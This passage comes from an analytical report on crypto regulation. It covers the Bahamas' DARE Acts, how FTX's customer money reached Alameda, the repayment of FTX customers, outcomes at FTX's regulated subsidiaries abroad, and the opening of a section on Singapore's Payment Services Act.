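| Company | Incorporated in | Business | Registered in the Bahamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Digital Markets | The Bahamas | Exchange services | Yes |
| FTX Trading | Antigua and Barbuda | Operated the international exchange and originally held the contracts with its customers | No |
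| Alameda Research | Delaware and the British Virgin Islands | Traded crypto for its own account, including on FTX | No |
| West Realm Shires, known as FTX US | Delaware | Exchange for American customers | No |

The distinction was public from the start. Digital Money Box's *FTX Relocates From Hong Kong to Bitcoin-Friendly Bahamas* reported that FTX remained incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda. But most customers probably saw only one brand and one website, and heard FTX's founder say it was regulated in the Bahamas.

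Under the bill's wording, Alameda could have people working in Nassau beside FTX's staff and still fall outside the act. The bill counted anyone who "operates as a market maker for digital assets" as a provider of crypto services, and Alameda was a market maker on FTX, continually offering to buy and sell so that other traders could find a counterparty. But the bill treated a company as working from within the Bahamas only if it was incorporated there, and Alameda was incorporated abroad. A foreign company was covered if it offered services to Bahamian residents, but Alameda traded mainly for itself.

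The Commission's own description of its method fits this reading. IFC Review's *Navigating the Digital Frontier*, written from the regulator's side, describes the act as regulating the "stated or intended activity" of a firm that applies to register. This works reasonably well when the applicant is the whole business, but it is a poor way to understand a group whose main risk lies in loans between its companies.

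The Commission could still require FTX Digital Markets to provide information relevant to its operations, which plainly included its dealings with Alameda, a large market maker under the same owner. The application forms covered the company's owners. Bloomberg News' *Bankman-Fried's Crypto Exchange FTX Leaves Hong Kong for Bahamas* reported in September 2021 that the Bahamian company's first head, Ryan Salame, had come from Alameda. So the Commission had enough information to ask how FTX kept its customers' money away from Alameda. Checking the answer would have been much harder, because it required the bank records and ledgers of companies registered elsewhere. Most of the money missing when FTX collapsed in November 2022 had gone to Alameda.

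The Commission may also have received warnings through reports of suspicious transactions. Of the 342 such reports about crypto that it received in 2022, about 330 concerned FTX, according to The Tribune's *Digital asset transactions dropped 70% after FTX* (2026). The published total does not separate reports sent before November from those sent after customers had lost access to their money, so it does not show how much the regulator knew beforehand.

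### The size of the regulator

When the DARE Act was new, the Commission already supervised 161 securities firms, 713 investment funds, 48 fund administrators and 340 financial and corporate service providers, according to a talk at the University of Cambridge by its executive director, Christina Rolle (2021, *Overview*). Crypto exchanges added to this workload. In January 2022, investors valued FTX's international business at $32 billion, more than twice the annual output of the Bahamas.

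The regulator was shorter of experience and reach than of staff, since FTX employed only about 300 people. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *AML/CFT/CPF Activity Report 2021-2025* (2026) says the Commission more than doubled its yearly examinations over those five years while building up its team, which suggests it could do much less in 2021.

The Bahamian regulator's small size does not fully explain why it missed FTX's transfers to Alameda. Authorities in the United States, Japan and Cyprus had licensed other parts of the group, and they missed the transfers too. A larger Bahamian regulator with the legal right to trace money through the group would have had a better chance of noticing them.

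The country's international ratings did not reflect the problem. In December 2022, a month after FTX failed, the Bahamas was rated compliant or largely compliant with all 40 FATF recommendations. The Central Bank of The Bahamas says it was the sixth jurisdiction in the FATF's worldwide network to achieve this. These standards cover financial crime, and a country can meet all of them while an exchange lends out its customers' coins.

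### The new law of 2024

*The Future of Digital Assets* (2022), a white paper published by the Bahamas Office of the Prime Minister in April 2022, described the country as one of the first to regulate crypto businesses comprehensively. That same month, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas was compiling a review of gaps and ambiguities in the law, according to its *DARE Bill 2023 Consultation Document* (2023). FTX's failure seven months later sped up a reform that had already begun. The Commission hired the law firm Hogan Lovells to draft a new bill and compared the 2020 act with rules in the EU, Hong Kong and New York.

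The Bahamas' *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024* (2024) replaced the first DARE Act on 29 July 2024. Its most relevant change was to bring custody under the same law as exchanges, and it has a separate section for exchanges that hold customers' assets. According to CryptoSlate's *Bahamas Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act 2024 (DARE Act 2024)*, custodians must segregate customers' assets, keep separate ledger accounts for them, and get a customer's consent before pooling their coins with those of other customers. They must also keep the assets accessible to clients. An inspector can check compliance with each duty against records, which was difficult under the 2020 Act's general wording.

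The act also covers staking, in which a holder locks up coins to help run a blockchain and earns a reward. Customers who let an exchange stake their coins may be unable to get them back quickly, and may lose some if the software malfunctions. Firms that stake customers' coins or run staking pools now have to make disclosures about their staking.

The act sets registration requirements for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar, and lists acceptable reserves, according to FinTech Futures' *The Bahamas Introduces Transformative Digital Asset Legislation*. It bans algorithmic stablecoins, which try to hold their price through trading incentives instead of reserves. One of these, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that the act also added advice, asset management and derivatives to the regulated activities and set new disclosure and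 financial reporting requirements.

### Whether the first regime worked

The Commission maintains that the 2020 act was a robust law designed to protect investors, and Bahamian officials have pointed to how quickly the Commission acted when FTX failed. The act let it suspend a business without notice to protect the public. On 10 November 2022, a day before most of the group sought bankruptcy protection in the United States, the Commission suspended FTX Digital Markets and had a court appoint a provisional liquidator. Without a dedicated law and a locally registered company, it might have lost days arguing about its powers.

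Critics reply that customers needed protection before the money was gone. In Fortune (2022), one asked how the government had failed to screen FTX properly before welcoming it, and CoinGeek says the theft showed that the country's laws were inadequate. The critics have the stronger argument. The Commission showed that it could close a failing exchange quickly, which is a strength, but the later addition of express custody duties suggests that the first law did not protect customers well enough. The April 2022 review is evidence of the Commission's diligence, but it also means that the Commission was looking for gaps in the law while FTX was still taking deposits under it.

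A clear statutory duty to segregate customer assets would have helped only if someone had checked the wallets and bank accounts. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud and would presumably have lied about segregation too.

In 2024 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas penalised a registered crypto business $221.5 million. The Commission's *Enforcement Report 2024-2025* (2026) does not name the business, but says it was being wound up and that the penalty ranks behind repayments to clients. It is almost certainly FTX Digital Markets, the only registrant that the Commission's register lists as in liquidation. The Tribune's *Securities Commission imposes $221.7m penalties over two years* (2026) presents the two-year total as a sign of more aggressive enforcement, but all the other firms the Commission supervises account for about $200,000 of it.

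### The industry in 2026

The collapse did not drive crypto firms away for long. The Bahamas had ten at the end of 2022, and the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2026) lists 34 at the end of June 2026, excluding the suspended FTX company. They include two Bitfinex companies, Gate, the American firm Galaxy, and OKX, which also has a Maltese licence. One conditional registration belongs to a company led by Przemysław Kral, whose Polish exchange, then called BitBay, announced a move to Malta in 2018. Bermuda, with less than a fifth of the population, had 56 digital asset businesses in August, according to Bell (2026) in *Premier*.

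A registered firm may have little local presence. By October the Commission considered only 20 of its 35 registrants active. On the June register, three firms gave the same co-working suites as their address, and one person was the compliance officer of four firms. Sharing compliance staff is common in small financial centres, and the 2020 bill expressly allowed firms to outsource the role. It is more worrying that four firms, including OKX and both Bitfinex companies, had no compliance officer listed. The Commission has to approve each appointment, so some of these vacancies may be short gaps while it considers a candidate.

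The industry's volume has recovered much less. Blockchain transactions connected to the Bahamas fell by more than 70% between late 2022 and the end of 2023, partly because crypto markets fell everywhere. The Commission's estimates, as The Tribune reports them, work out at about $25 million a month between September 2024 and December 2025, and about $10 million a month in the first seven months of 2026. So firms still wanted to register in the Bahamas despite the damage to its reputation, but none has replaced the business that FTX brought.

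Yet registered firms reported 2.159 million clients and $33.65 billion in customer assets. Only 1,376 of those clients, with $16.5 million between them, live in the Bahamas. Assets on this scale are hard to reconcile with $10 million a month in transactions. The assets may hardly move, or trades may happen mostly inside the firms' own books. Affiliates abroad may also hold many of the coins in wallets that the Commission's tracing does not connect to the Bahamas. In that case the regulator would again depend on companies outside its register.

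Supervision has become more active. Between January and October 2026, the Commission assessed 17 of its 20 active crypto firms, and its 16 examinations produced 82 findings, more than half of them about late or missing filings. The examinations tested controls against financial crime, so they provide little evidence about whether the $33.65 billion is there. In August, the Commission also proposed screening the firms' crypto wallets. Rolle said this would help ensure that firms used the wallets properly, according to The Tribune's *Digital wallet screening to put Bahamas ‘in step’ with world* (2026).

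## The collapse of FTX and the repayment of its customers

The team that took over FTX found that it owed customers about $8.7 billion when it failed, The Block reported. Most of the missing money had gone to Alameda Research, the trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried also controlled. At his trial in 2023, his former deputies described how the money got there. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeals court decision that upheld his conviction, summarises their evidence. An independent examiner appointed by the Delaware bankruptcy court also reviewed the investigations into the group (Cleary, 2024, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*).

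The main witnesses had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences, and an appeals court reads trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. But FTX's code and bank records supported the witnesses' account of events, and Bankman-Fried's appeal did not seriously dispute it.

### How deposits reached Alameda

In its early days FTX had no bank account for customers' dollars. It told customers to wire money to Alameda's accounts, then credited the customers with the same amount on the exchange. In April 2021 North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary, obtained US bank accounts for the same purpose. More than $3 billion had passed through the accounts by the end of that year, according to CoinGeek, although many banks had begun to question or reject the transfers. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and technology chief, testified that customers believed they were paying FTX when some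 of their money "went into Alameda's bank account instead".

An exchange can legitimately use another company as a payment agent to collect money and pass it on. Cleary reports that FTX's new managers allege, in a lawsuit still pending in 2024, that the company's former chief lawyer, Daniel Friedberg, drafted a backdated agreement giving Alameda this role. Even a genuine agreement would not have entitled Alameda to spend the deposits.

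Alameda could also take assets through its own trading account on FTX. Other customers could borrow to trade, but only within limits. For example, a customer might put up $1,000, borrow $4,000 and buy $5,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 15%, the bitcoin is worth $4,250 and only $250 of the customer's money is left. At about that point the exchange's software sells the bitcoin to keep the customer from owing more than the account holds. This automatic liquidation protects the other customers, whose assets may have funded the loan.

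Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges for Alameda into FTX's code. Alameda could keep withdrawing after its balance fell below zero, and it was exempt from automatic liquidation. Its $65 billion credit line was more than seven times what FTX owed its customers at the end, so it set no practical limit. In its first report, the team that took over FTX described Alameda's "effectively limitless ability to trade and withdraw assets", according to The Block.

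FTX's books could look orderly even after Alameda withdrew customers' coins. Suppose customers deposit 100 coins and Alameda, which has deposited nothing, withdraws 60. The books show balances of 100 for customers and minus 60 for Alameda, which add up to the 40 coins left in the wallets. Nothing looks wrong unless someone asks whether Alameda can return the 60. A regulator enforcing segregation would compare the 100 coins owed to customers with the 40 held and find the shortfall.

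Alameda had a plausible reason for some of its privileges, since it was FTX's main market maker and market makers often need credit when prices move sharply. But Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX kept customers' assets safe and did not invest them, and customers had not agreed to lend to Alameda.

### FTT as collateral

FTX's own token, FTT, made Alameda look much richer than it was. FTX created 350 million FTT in 2019 and set half aside for the company. It sold about 73 million before the token was listed, for 10 to 80 cents each. Holders received discounts on trading fees, and FTX promised to spend part of its revenue on buying and destroying tokens, which tied the price to the success of the exchange. FTT reached about $85 in September 2021.

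Alameda held a large share of the supply of FTT and pledged it as collateral for loans. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Alameda programmed trading bots to support the token's price, which would have inflated the apparent value of that collateral. Lenders who accepted FTT as collateral were relying on the financial health of the same group that owed them money.

Crypto prices collapsed in 2022. Alameda's assets had exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but by June 2022 the gap had shrunk to about $10 billion, and lenders began to call in loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. Customers' money also paid for venture investments, property and political donations. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, said Bankman-Fried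 was not surprised to hear that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange.

Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had defrauded nobody, that he learned only in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, and that he believed Alameda could cover the debt. He said his biggest mistake was not having a dedicated risk management team. FTX was badly run, and its new managers described executives joking about losing track of millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2023). But careless bookkeeping does not explain why FTX's code exempted Alameda from rules that applied to other customers.

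### What insiders and regulators could have noticed

Some employees raised concerns well before the collapse. Cleary reports that a law firm working for the bankrupt companies found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. One was a lawyer at Alameda who questioned its governance and its handling of customers' funds without a money-transmitting licence. Friedberg fired the lawyer, who received $2 million after less than three months at the firm. An executive at FTX's American exchange, who had complained that the group misled regulators and investors, agreed to a settlement worth more than $16 million. FTX investigated neither complaint. A regulator might have learned more by interviewing former staff than by reading only the company's filings.

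In their second report, FTX's new managers accused its former leaders of moving the group from the United States to Hong Kong and then to the Bahamas to avoid detection, according to Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*. If so, they shopped for jurisdictions to hide a fraud. However, the managers making this accusation were suing former executives, and Bankman-Fried gave ordinary reasons for the move to the Bahamas.

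FTX mixed customers' money with its own from the start, about two years before it moved to Nassau, so the problem did not begin in the Bahamas. US banks had handled many of the deposits. The fraud had already gone undetected in larger financial centres, and the Bahamian regulator failed to detect it for another 14 months.

### The run on FTX

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It listed $14.6 billion of assets, including $3.66 billion of FTT that Alameda was free to sell and another $2.16 billion of FTT described as collateral. The two FTT holdings made up about 40% of the total and exceeded the $5.1 billion value of all the FTT then in circulation, so Alameda could not have sold them at the stated price.

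Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, announced on 6 November that his exchange would sell its remaining FTT. Binance had received much of it in 2021, when FTX bought back Binance's stake and paid partly in tokens. Ellison publicly offered to buy all of Binance's FTT at $22 per token. The price held briefly, then fell. Customers rushed to withdraw, and Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine, but later deleted the post.

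Bankman-Fried said customers had withdrawn $6 billion in the 72 hours to the morning of 8 November. FTX stopped crypto withdrawals that afternoon, when FTT was at about $4. Binance agreed in principle to buy FTX the same day but dropped the deal on 9 November, after looking at FTX's finances.

FTX had no central bank to borrow from, but its main problem was missing assets rather than a temporary shortage of cash. John Ray, the restructuring specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried, later told the sentencing judge that when the exchange filed for bankruptcy, it held only 105 bitcoin but owed customers nearly 100,000.

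### The tip, the freeze and the Bahamian withdrawals

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas learned of the central fraud on 9 November, a day after customers had lost access to their money. Ryan Salame, co-head of the Bahamian company, told the Commission that FTX might have sent customers' assets to Alameda to cover its losses. Christina Rolle, the Commission's executive director, asked the police to investigate.

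On 10 November the Commission suspended FTX Digital Markets, and the Supreme Court of The Bahamas appointed the lawyer Brian Simms as provisional liquidator, according to the *Twenty-Third Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge* (2024).

Customers in the Bahamas, meanwhile, could briefly withdraw their money. Bankman-Fried had written to the attorney general offering to reopen withdrawals for them, and on 10 November FTX announced that it was doing so to comply with Bahamian regulation. About 1,500 people withdrew roughly $100 million. Some customers elsewhere tried to get their own money out by buying digital collectibles from Bahamian account holders at inflated prices. The Commission denied having authorised or suggested the withdrawals and warned that a court might reverse them.

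There is no good evidence that the Bahamian government ordered this, and Bankman-Fried had his own reasons to please the authorities where he lived. Still, the episode shows that foreign customers of firms in any haven face a risk that a failing firm that cannot repay everyone may first pay the customers whose government can arrest its executives.

Bankman-Fried resigned on 11 November, and more than 100 FTX companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under a court's protection. FTX Digital Markets was not among them. That night somebody stole several hundred million dollars of crypto from the group's wallets. The next day the Bahamian regulator had other FTX coins moved to a wallet it controlled, saying it needed to protect them. Police in Nassau arrested Bankman-Fried on 12 December at the request of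 the United States.

### Bahamian liquidators against the US estate

After the collapse, two sets of officials claimed to act for the same customers. Simms and two partners of the accounting firm PwC, Kevin Cambridge and Peter Greaves, were liquidating the Bahamian company under Bahamian law. Ray was running the companies in Chapter 11, whose combined assets are known as the estate.

Ray's team and the liquidators of FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian company, disagreed about which company the exchange's customers belonged to. FTX Trading, the Antiguan company, had originally held the contracts, but new terms of service in May 2022 named FTX Digital Markets as the provider of many services. If those terms had moved the customers to FTX Digital Markets, the liquidators could argue that the assets backing their accounts had moved too. Ray's team rejected this and in March 2023 asked the Delaware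 court to rule that FTX Digital Markets had no ownership interest in the exchange's crypto, cash or technology.

| Assets | Position after the collapse |
|---|---|
| Crypto moved on 12 November 2022 | Held by the Bahamian regulator |
| Property in the Bahamas | Owned by FTX Property Holdings, a company in the US bankruptcy, against which FTX Digital Markets later had an agreed claim of $256 million |
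| $143 million belonging to FTX Digital Markets at two US banks | Frozen by the US Department of Justice |
| Most of the group's other crypto, cash and investments | Controlled by the US estate |

They also disagreed about the value of the crypto the regulator held. In December 2022 the Commission said it had been worth more than $3.5 billion when it was moved. The US estate replied that it had been worth only $296 million, even if the FTT in it could have been sold at market price. The estate counted about 195 million FTT tokens, more than half of all ever created. Nobody could have sold that many after FTX failed, so the lower figure was much closer to the truth and probably still too high. Both sides later agreed to value customers' claims to FTT at zero.

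Cambridge and the other liquidators eventually concluded that there was "no realistic prospect" of separating the Bahamian company's affairs from those of its parent. On 19 December 2023 they signed a settlement with the estate, and courts in both countries approved it in January 2024. The two sides agreed to pool assets for customers of the international exchange. Customers could choose either process and would receive substantially the same payments at about the same time. The estate also agreed to lend the liquidators $45 million for their expenses and to let them lead the sale of the Bahamian property. In April 2024 the Commission handed all the crypto it had taken to the US estate.

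FTX's registration in Nassau gave customers a second forum for their claims, but an American bankruptcy court determined most of what they would receive. The Bahamian court adopted the American values for 1,321 digital assets, and most of the money came from the US estate. The Bahamian liquidators contacted more than a million customers and had received 41,264 customer claims, for $867 million, by the August 2024 deadline. Customers who made no choice stayed in the US process, so these figures do not show that customers preferred American courts.

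The theft of 11 November supports the Commission's argument that FTX's coins were unsafe where they were. But the dispute that followed led to a year of expensive litigation over a corporate boundary that FTX had ignored.

### Convictions and the appeal

In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him. Ellison received two years, while Wang and Singh avoided prison. Salame, who had tipped off the Bahamian regulator, pleaded guilty to campaign finance and unlicensed money-transmitting offences but did not testify for the prosecution. He received seven and a half years.

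Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that FTX and Alameda had enough assets to eventually repay everyone. The appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. Parker explains that the fraud was complete when Bankman-Fried took customers' money by deception, even if he sincerely believed he could return it. The court relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that a fraud conviction does not require proof that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss.

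Kaplan had already refused a new trial in April, according to White in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon days before the appeal ruling (Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*, 2026). On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asks the Court to decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of prosecution and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

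### What "118 percent" meant for one bitcoin

In May 2024 the estate said that creditors with claims of up to $50,000, about 98% of creditors by number, would receive around 118% of what they were owed. The extra 18 points were interest, at 9% a year for two years. The amount owed was the dollar value of each account on 11 November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and crypto prices were very low. Many headline writers nevertheless took the announcement to mean that customers would get back everything and more.

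Whether FTX's customers "got their money back" depends heavily on what they had deposited. The court valued one bitcoin at $16,871, so a customer who had one on the exchange would have received about $19,908 from a payment of 118%. When the first payments went out on 18 February 2025, one bitcoin cost around $96,000. The customer could have bought about 0.21 of a bitcoin and was roughly $76,000 short of replacing the coin. A customer who had left $16,871 in cash on FTX would have received the same $19,908, which is a reasonable return on cash.

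American bankruptcy law generally requires courts to value claims in dollars on the date of the filing. The estate did not have the missing bitcoin, so paying bitcoin owners at the 2025 price would have taken money from customers who held dollars or coins that had done less well. Customers replied that FTX's terms of service had promised them ownership of their coins, so they should get back the coins themselves rather than their low price on the filing date. That argument would have been much stronger if FTX had kept customers' coins separate from its own assets.

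Some customers received far less than 118% because, in the first months after the collapse, they sold their claims to investors for less than 20 cents on the dollar and gave up the later payments.

### Payments so far

The court confirmed the repayment plan in October 2024. Small claims were paid first, in February 2025, and a second round in May paid out more than $5 billion. The table shows later payments on larger claims, using figures from Blockworks' *FTX Recovery Trust to distribute ~$1.6B in September payout*, The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors* (2026) and Unchained. The percentages for March 2026 are calculated from the increases announced in July.

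| Payment | Amount | Total paid to FTX.com customers, as a share of claims | Total paid to US customers, as a share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.6 billion | 78% | 95% |
| March 2026 | $2.2 billion | 96% | 100% |
| 31 July 2026 | About $900 million | 105% | 105% |

The estate announced the July payment as its fifth (FTX, 2026). The Bahamian liquidators set the same date for their own payment in FTX Digital Markets' *Notice of Distribution Record Date for the next Distribution* (2026), so the promise of parallel treatment seems to have held. Holders of small claims have now received 120% of their claims. Holders of larger claims waited longer and have so far recovered their 2022 dollar balances plus part of the promised interest. In 2024 the liquidators projected that these larger holders might eventually get as much as 143%, helped by money that government agencies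 agreed to give up.

Much of this recovery was due to luck. Crypto prices rose after 2022, which raised the value of the coins the estate did hold, and some of Bankman-Fried's investments did well. The best known is his $500 million stake in the AI developer Anthropic. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The $117.6 billion figure is FTX's old 7.84% holding multiplied by a company value of $1.5 trillion. It doesn't account for the new shares Anthropic has issued since, which would have reduced the percentage. The estate's job was also to repay creditors, who would have borne the loss if it had kept the shares and their price had fallen.

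The Anthropic sale raised less than a tenth of the $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion that the estate expected in 2024 to collect for all its creditors. The rest came from other investments, crypto, cash and legal claims. The estate is still suing Binance for $1.76 billion over the 2021 share buyback, and a Delaware judge has dismissed some of its claims but let the case continue (Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*).

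If the investments had failed or crypto prices had stayed low, customers would have recovered much less, even with the same frauds and the same Bahamian law. The recovery rate is therefore poor evidence of how well FTX was supervised. The outcomes for customers of FTX's other regulated companies are more informative.

### FTX's subsidiaries in Japan, the United States, Europe and Australia

FTX operated under several regulators at once, and its customers fared very differently from one another. Its collapse is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on what crypto rules achieved, because the same people controlled every company when the group failed.

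| Company | Main regulator | Outcome for customers |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Japan | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Assets segregated, withdrawals open from 21 February 2023 |
| LedgerX, the US derivatives business | US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Assets segregated, business stayed open |
| FTX US, the US exchange | Mainly state licensing authorities | Shortfall, with customers repaid through the bankruptcy |
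| FTX EU, in Cyprus | Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission | Cash reportedly segregated, but repayment slow |
| FTX Australia | Australian Securities and Investments Commission | Local companies in administration, most customers dependent on the main bankruptcy |

Japan had written its rules after expensive failures at its own exchanges, including Mt. Gox. Exchanges had to keep at least 95% of customers' crypto in offline wallets, match the rest with their own coins, and hold customers' cash in trust. Accountants checked every year that customers' assets were kept separate from the exchange's, and customers had a claim to those assets ahead of other creditors. On 10 November 2022 the authorities also ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country, so that its parent could not withdraw them.

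FTX Japan was one of the companies in the US bankruptcy, but its lawyers confirmed that customers' assets did not belong to the estate. Customers began withdrawing in February 2023, two years before most other FTX customers received anything. They got their coins back instead of a dollar payment based on November prices, so a Japanese customer with one bitcoin could keep it and benefit from all of the later rise in its price.

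LedgerX never entered bankruptcy. Federal rules required it to keep customers' property separate, and the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, told a Senate committee in December 2022 that the property was still there and secure. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold LedgerX in 2023 for about $50 million.

These successes have other possible explanations. Both companies were much smaller than the international exchange, so taking their funds would not have covered a shortfall of several billion dollars. FTX had also bought both as working businesses, LedgerX in 2021 and the Japanese exchange in 2022. Each already had its own staff, systems and compliance habits, which Bankman-Fried had little time to change. LedgerX's business was also safer because its customers had to put up the full amount they could lose, which left little room for the kind of borrowing that Alameda did on FTX.

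Small size alone evidently did not protect customers. FTX US, like LedgerX, was much smaller than the international exchange, yet Cleary describes a shortfall at FTX US that its own general counsel had identified. FTX US owned LedgerX, so within one American group the parent was short of customers' assets while the subsidiary under federal segregation rules was not.

The effects of the rules are harder to separate from those of the inherited systems, partly because the rules had shaped those systems. A company that must keep coins offline, hold cash in trust and show its records to an auditor needs its own wallets and staff, which make it harder for a distant founder to move money by changing the code. The comparison supports specific rules that require companies to keep customer assets separate and that outsiders can check. It is weaker evidence of how much each part of the Japanese or American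 regime contributed.

Japan's regulator also had a stronger incentive to be strict than the Bahamian one, because FTX Japan's customers were mostly Japanese. Japan's law might therefore achieve less in a haven that copied it, unless the haven also had a reason to enforce it.

Segregating customers' funds did not guarantee quick repayment in Europe. Castor and Gerard, two journalists critical of the crypto industry, list Cyprus with Japan among the places where FTX had segregated funds properly. The Cypriot company opened a website for withdrawal requests in March 2023, but many customers were still waiting in 2025, when the exchange Backpack took over the company and their claims. Keeping the money separate protected it from Alameda, but someone still had to run the company, check customers' identities and pay them.

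FTX obtained its Australian licence by buying a company that already held one, which let it avoid much of the scrutiny a new applicant would face. The licence covered derivatives but not the ordinary buying and holding of crypto. FTX had about 30,000 Australian customers when its local companies went into administration on 11 November 2022, and most of those customers' coins appear to have been on the international exchange. The Australian regulator suspended the licence within days, but it had never had the power to inspect the international exchange's wallets.

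## Singapore: the payments law, the failures of 2022 and the closing of offshore business

Singapore needed crypto less than Malta or the Bahamas did, because it was already one of Asia's main financial centres when token sellers began arriving in 2017. Its regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), is also the central bank and supervises banks, insurers and fund managers. Crypto firms liked the low company taxes and the absence of a capital gains tax, and a Singapore address helped them win the trust of foreign banks and investors.

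MAS wanted only some of these firms. In *Money at a crossroads* (2022), Ravi Menon, then its managing director, said MAS was "excited about the potential to build a crypto or tokenised economy". Four months later, in *Yes to digital asset innovation, no to cryptocurrency speculation* (2022), he answered complaints about mixed signals. MAS hoped to attract firms that used blockchains to speed up international payments, trade finance and bond settlement, such as JP Morgan's digital asset unit. It also wanted to stop the public from speculating in cryptocurrencies. But exchanges earn much of their income from that speculation, so most of the industry was bound to find Singapore less welcoming than it had hoped.

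### What the Payment Services Act licensed

Singapore regulated crypto through a general payments law instead of writing a separate one. The Parliament of Singapore's *Payment Services Act 2019* (2019) merged older laws on payment systems and money-changers, and took effect on 28 January 2020. It covers seven services, including money transfers, e-wallets and money-changing, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Payment Services Bill passed to introduce new licensing regime* (2019). Another of the seven is dealing in "digital payment tokens" or running an exchange for them.

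A digital payment token is a unit of value that people can transfer, store or trade electronically. It must not be denominated in a currency or pegged to one by its issuer, and it must be accepted, or be intended to be accepted, as payment by some part of the public. Bitcoin fits this definition, while tokens that work like shares stayed under securities law. Small firms could apply for a standard licence, but firms that did more business needed a "major payment institution" licence, which carried more duties.

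The minister who presented the bill, Ong Ye Kung, named four risks in payments: loss of customers' money, money laundering and terrorist financing, incompatible payment systems, and technology failures. The act's rules for crypto firms dealt mainly with money laundering. Its definition of "money" excludes digital payment tokens, so its safeguards for customers' money did not cover their coins. A licensed exchange did not have to protect its customers' bitcoin the way a large e-wallet company had to protect the dollars it held for users.

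Menon explained that when crypto took off, regulators around the world saw money laundering and terrorist financing as the main dangers, because users trade through wallet addresses and pseudonyms. The FATF's new standards for crypto firms pushed Singapore to focus on the same risks. MAS, which had warned the public about cryptocurrencies since 2017, was also reluctant to make crypto look safe. It still worries about false reassurance, which was part of why it rejected a compensation scheme like deposit insurance in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Regulator Says Deposit-Insurance-Style Crypto Compensation Is Inappropriate*.

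In August 2022 Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the minister in charge of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), told parliament that most major jurisdictions had concentrated on the same risks (MAS, *Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Licences Awarded To DPT Service Providers*, 2022). That was true, but Japan had been regulating how exchanges kept customers' assets since 2017, and Singapore could have borrowed from those rules when it wrote its own law.

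### Five years without a licence

Firms that already offered crypto services when the act took effect could keep operating without a licence if they notified MAS by 27 February 2020, according to Conventus Law (2020), and applied for a licence by July. The exemption lasted until MAS decided on the application or the firm withdrew it, and MAS had no deadline for deciding. In July 2021, about 90 crypto firms were operating under the exemption, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Reply To Parliamentary Question On Digital Payment Token Service Provider Applicants* (2021).

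Nanyang Technological University (2021) reported that the first three licensees were the local payments firm Fomo Pay, the Australian exchange Independent Reserve and the brokerage arm of the Singaporean bank DBS. The table also uses Kapronasia's *Is Singapore having second thoughts about being a crypto hub?* and Fintech News Singapore's report of a count that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, gave parliament.

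| Date | Applications and licences |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 170 applications, of which 30 withdrawn and 2 rejected; no licences |
| October 2021 | First 3 licences |
| Around mid-2022 | 196 applications, of which 74 withdrawn and 3 rejected; 14 licences or approvals in principle |
| August 2022 | 6 full licences |
| Latest count | Nearly 300 applications, 37 licences |

About one applicant in eight has obtained a licence. Gan said that most of the others were rejected by MAS or withdrew after deciding they could not meet its requirements. Malta licensed nearly half of its formal applicants, but most firms there had given up before applying, so the two rates do not show which regulator was stricter.

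A serious drawback of the exemption became clear in 2025. The exchange Tokenize Xchange had operated under it since the act took effect. MAS finally rejected its application and told it to wind down, and the company could not repay its customers. Court-appointed managers estimated that it owed customers S$266.3 million (about $207 million). When an opposition member of parliament asked how many people in Singapore the closure had affected, Gan replied that MAS did not have the information because it did not regulate the company (Monetary Authority of Singapore, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On The Ceasing Of Operations*, 2025).

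Both MAS's website and the customer agreement had described the company as unlicensed. Still, the law had let the exchange hold customers' assets for more than five years while MAS considered whether it was fit to do so. Malta's exchanges also operated without licences at first, but for a much shorter time.

### Terraform, Three Arrows, Vauld and Hodlnaut

Four crypto firms with ties to Singapore failed between May and August 2022. None of them had a crypto licence from MAS.

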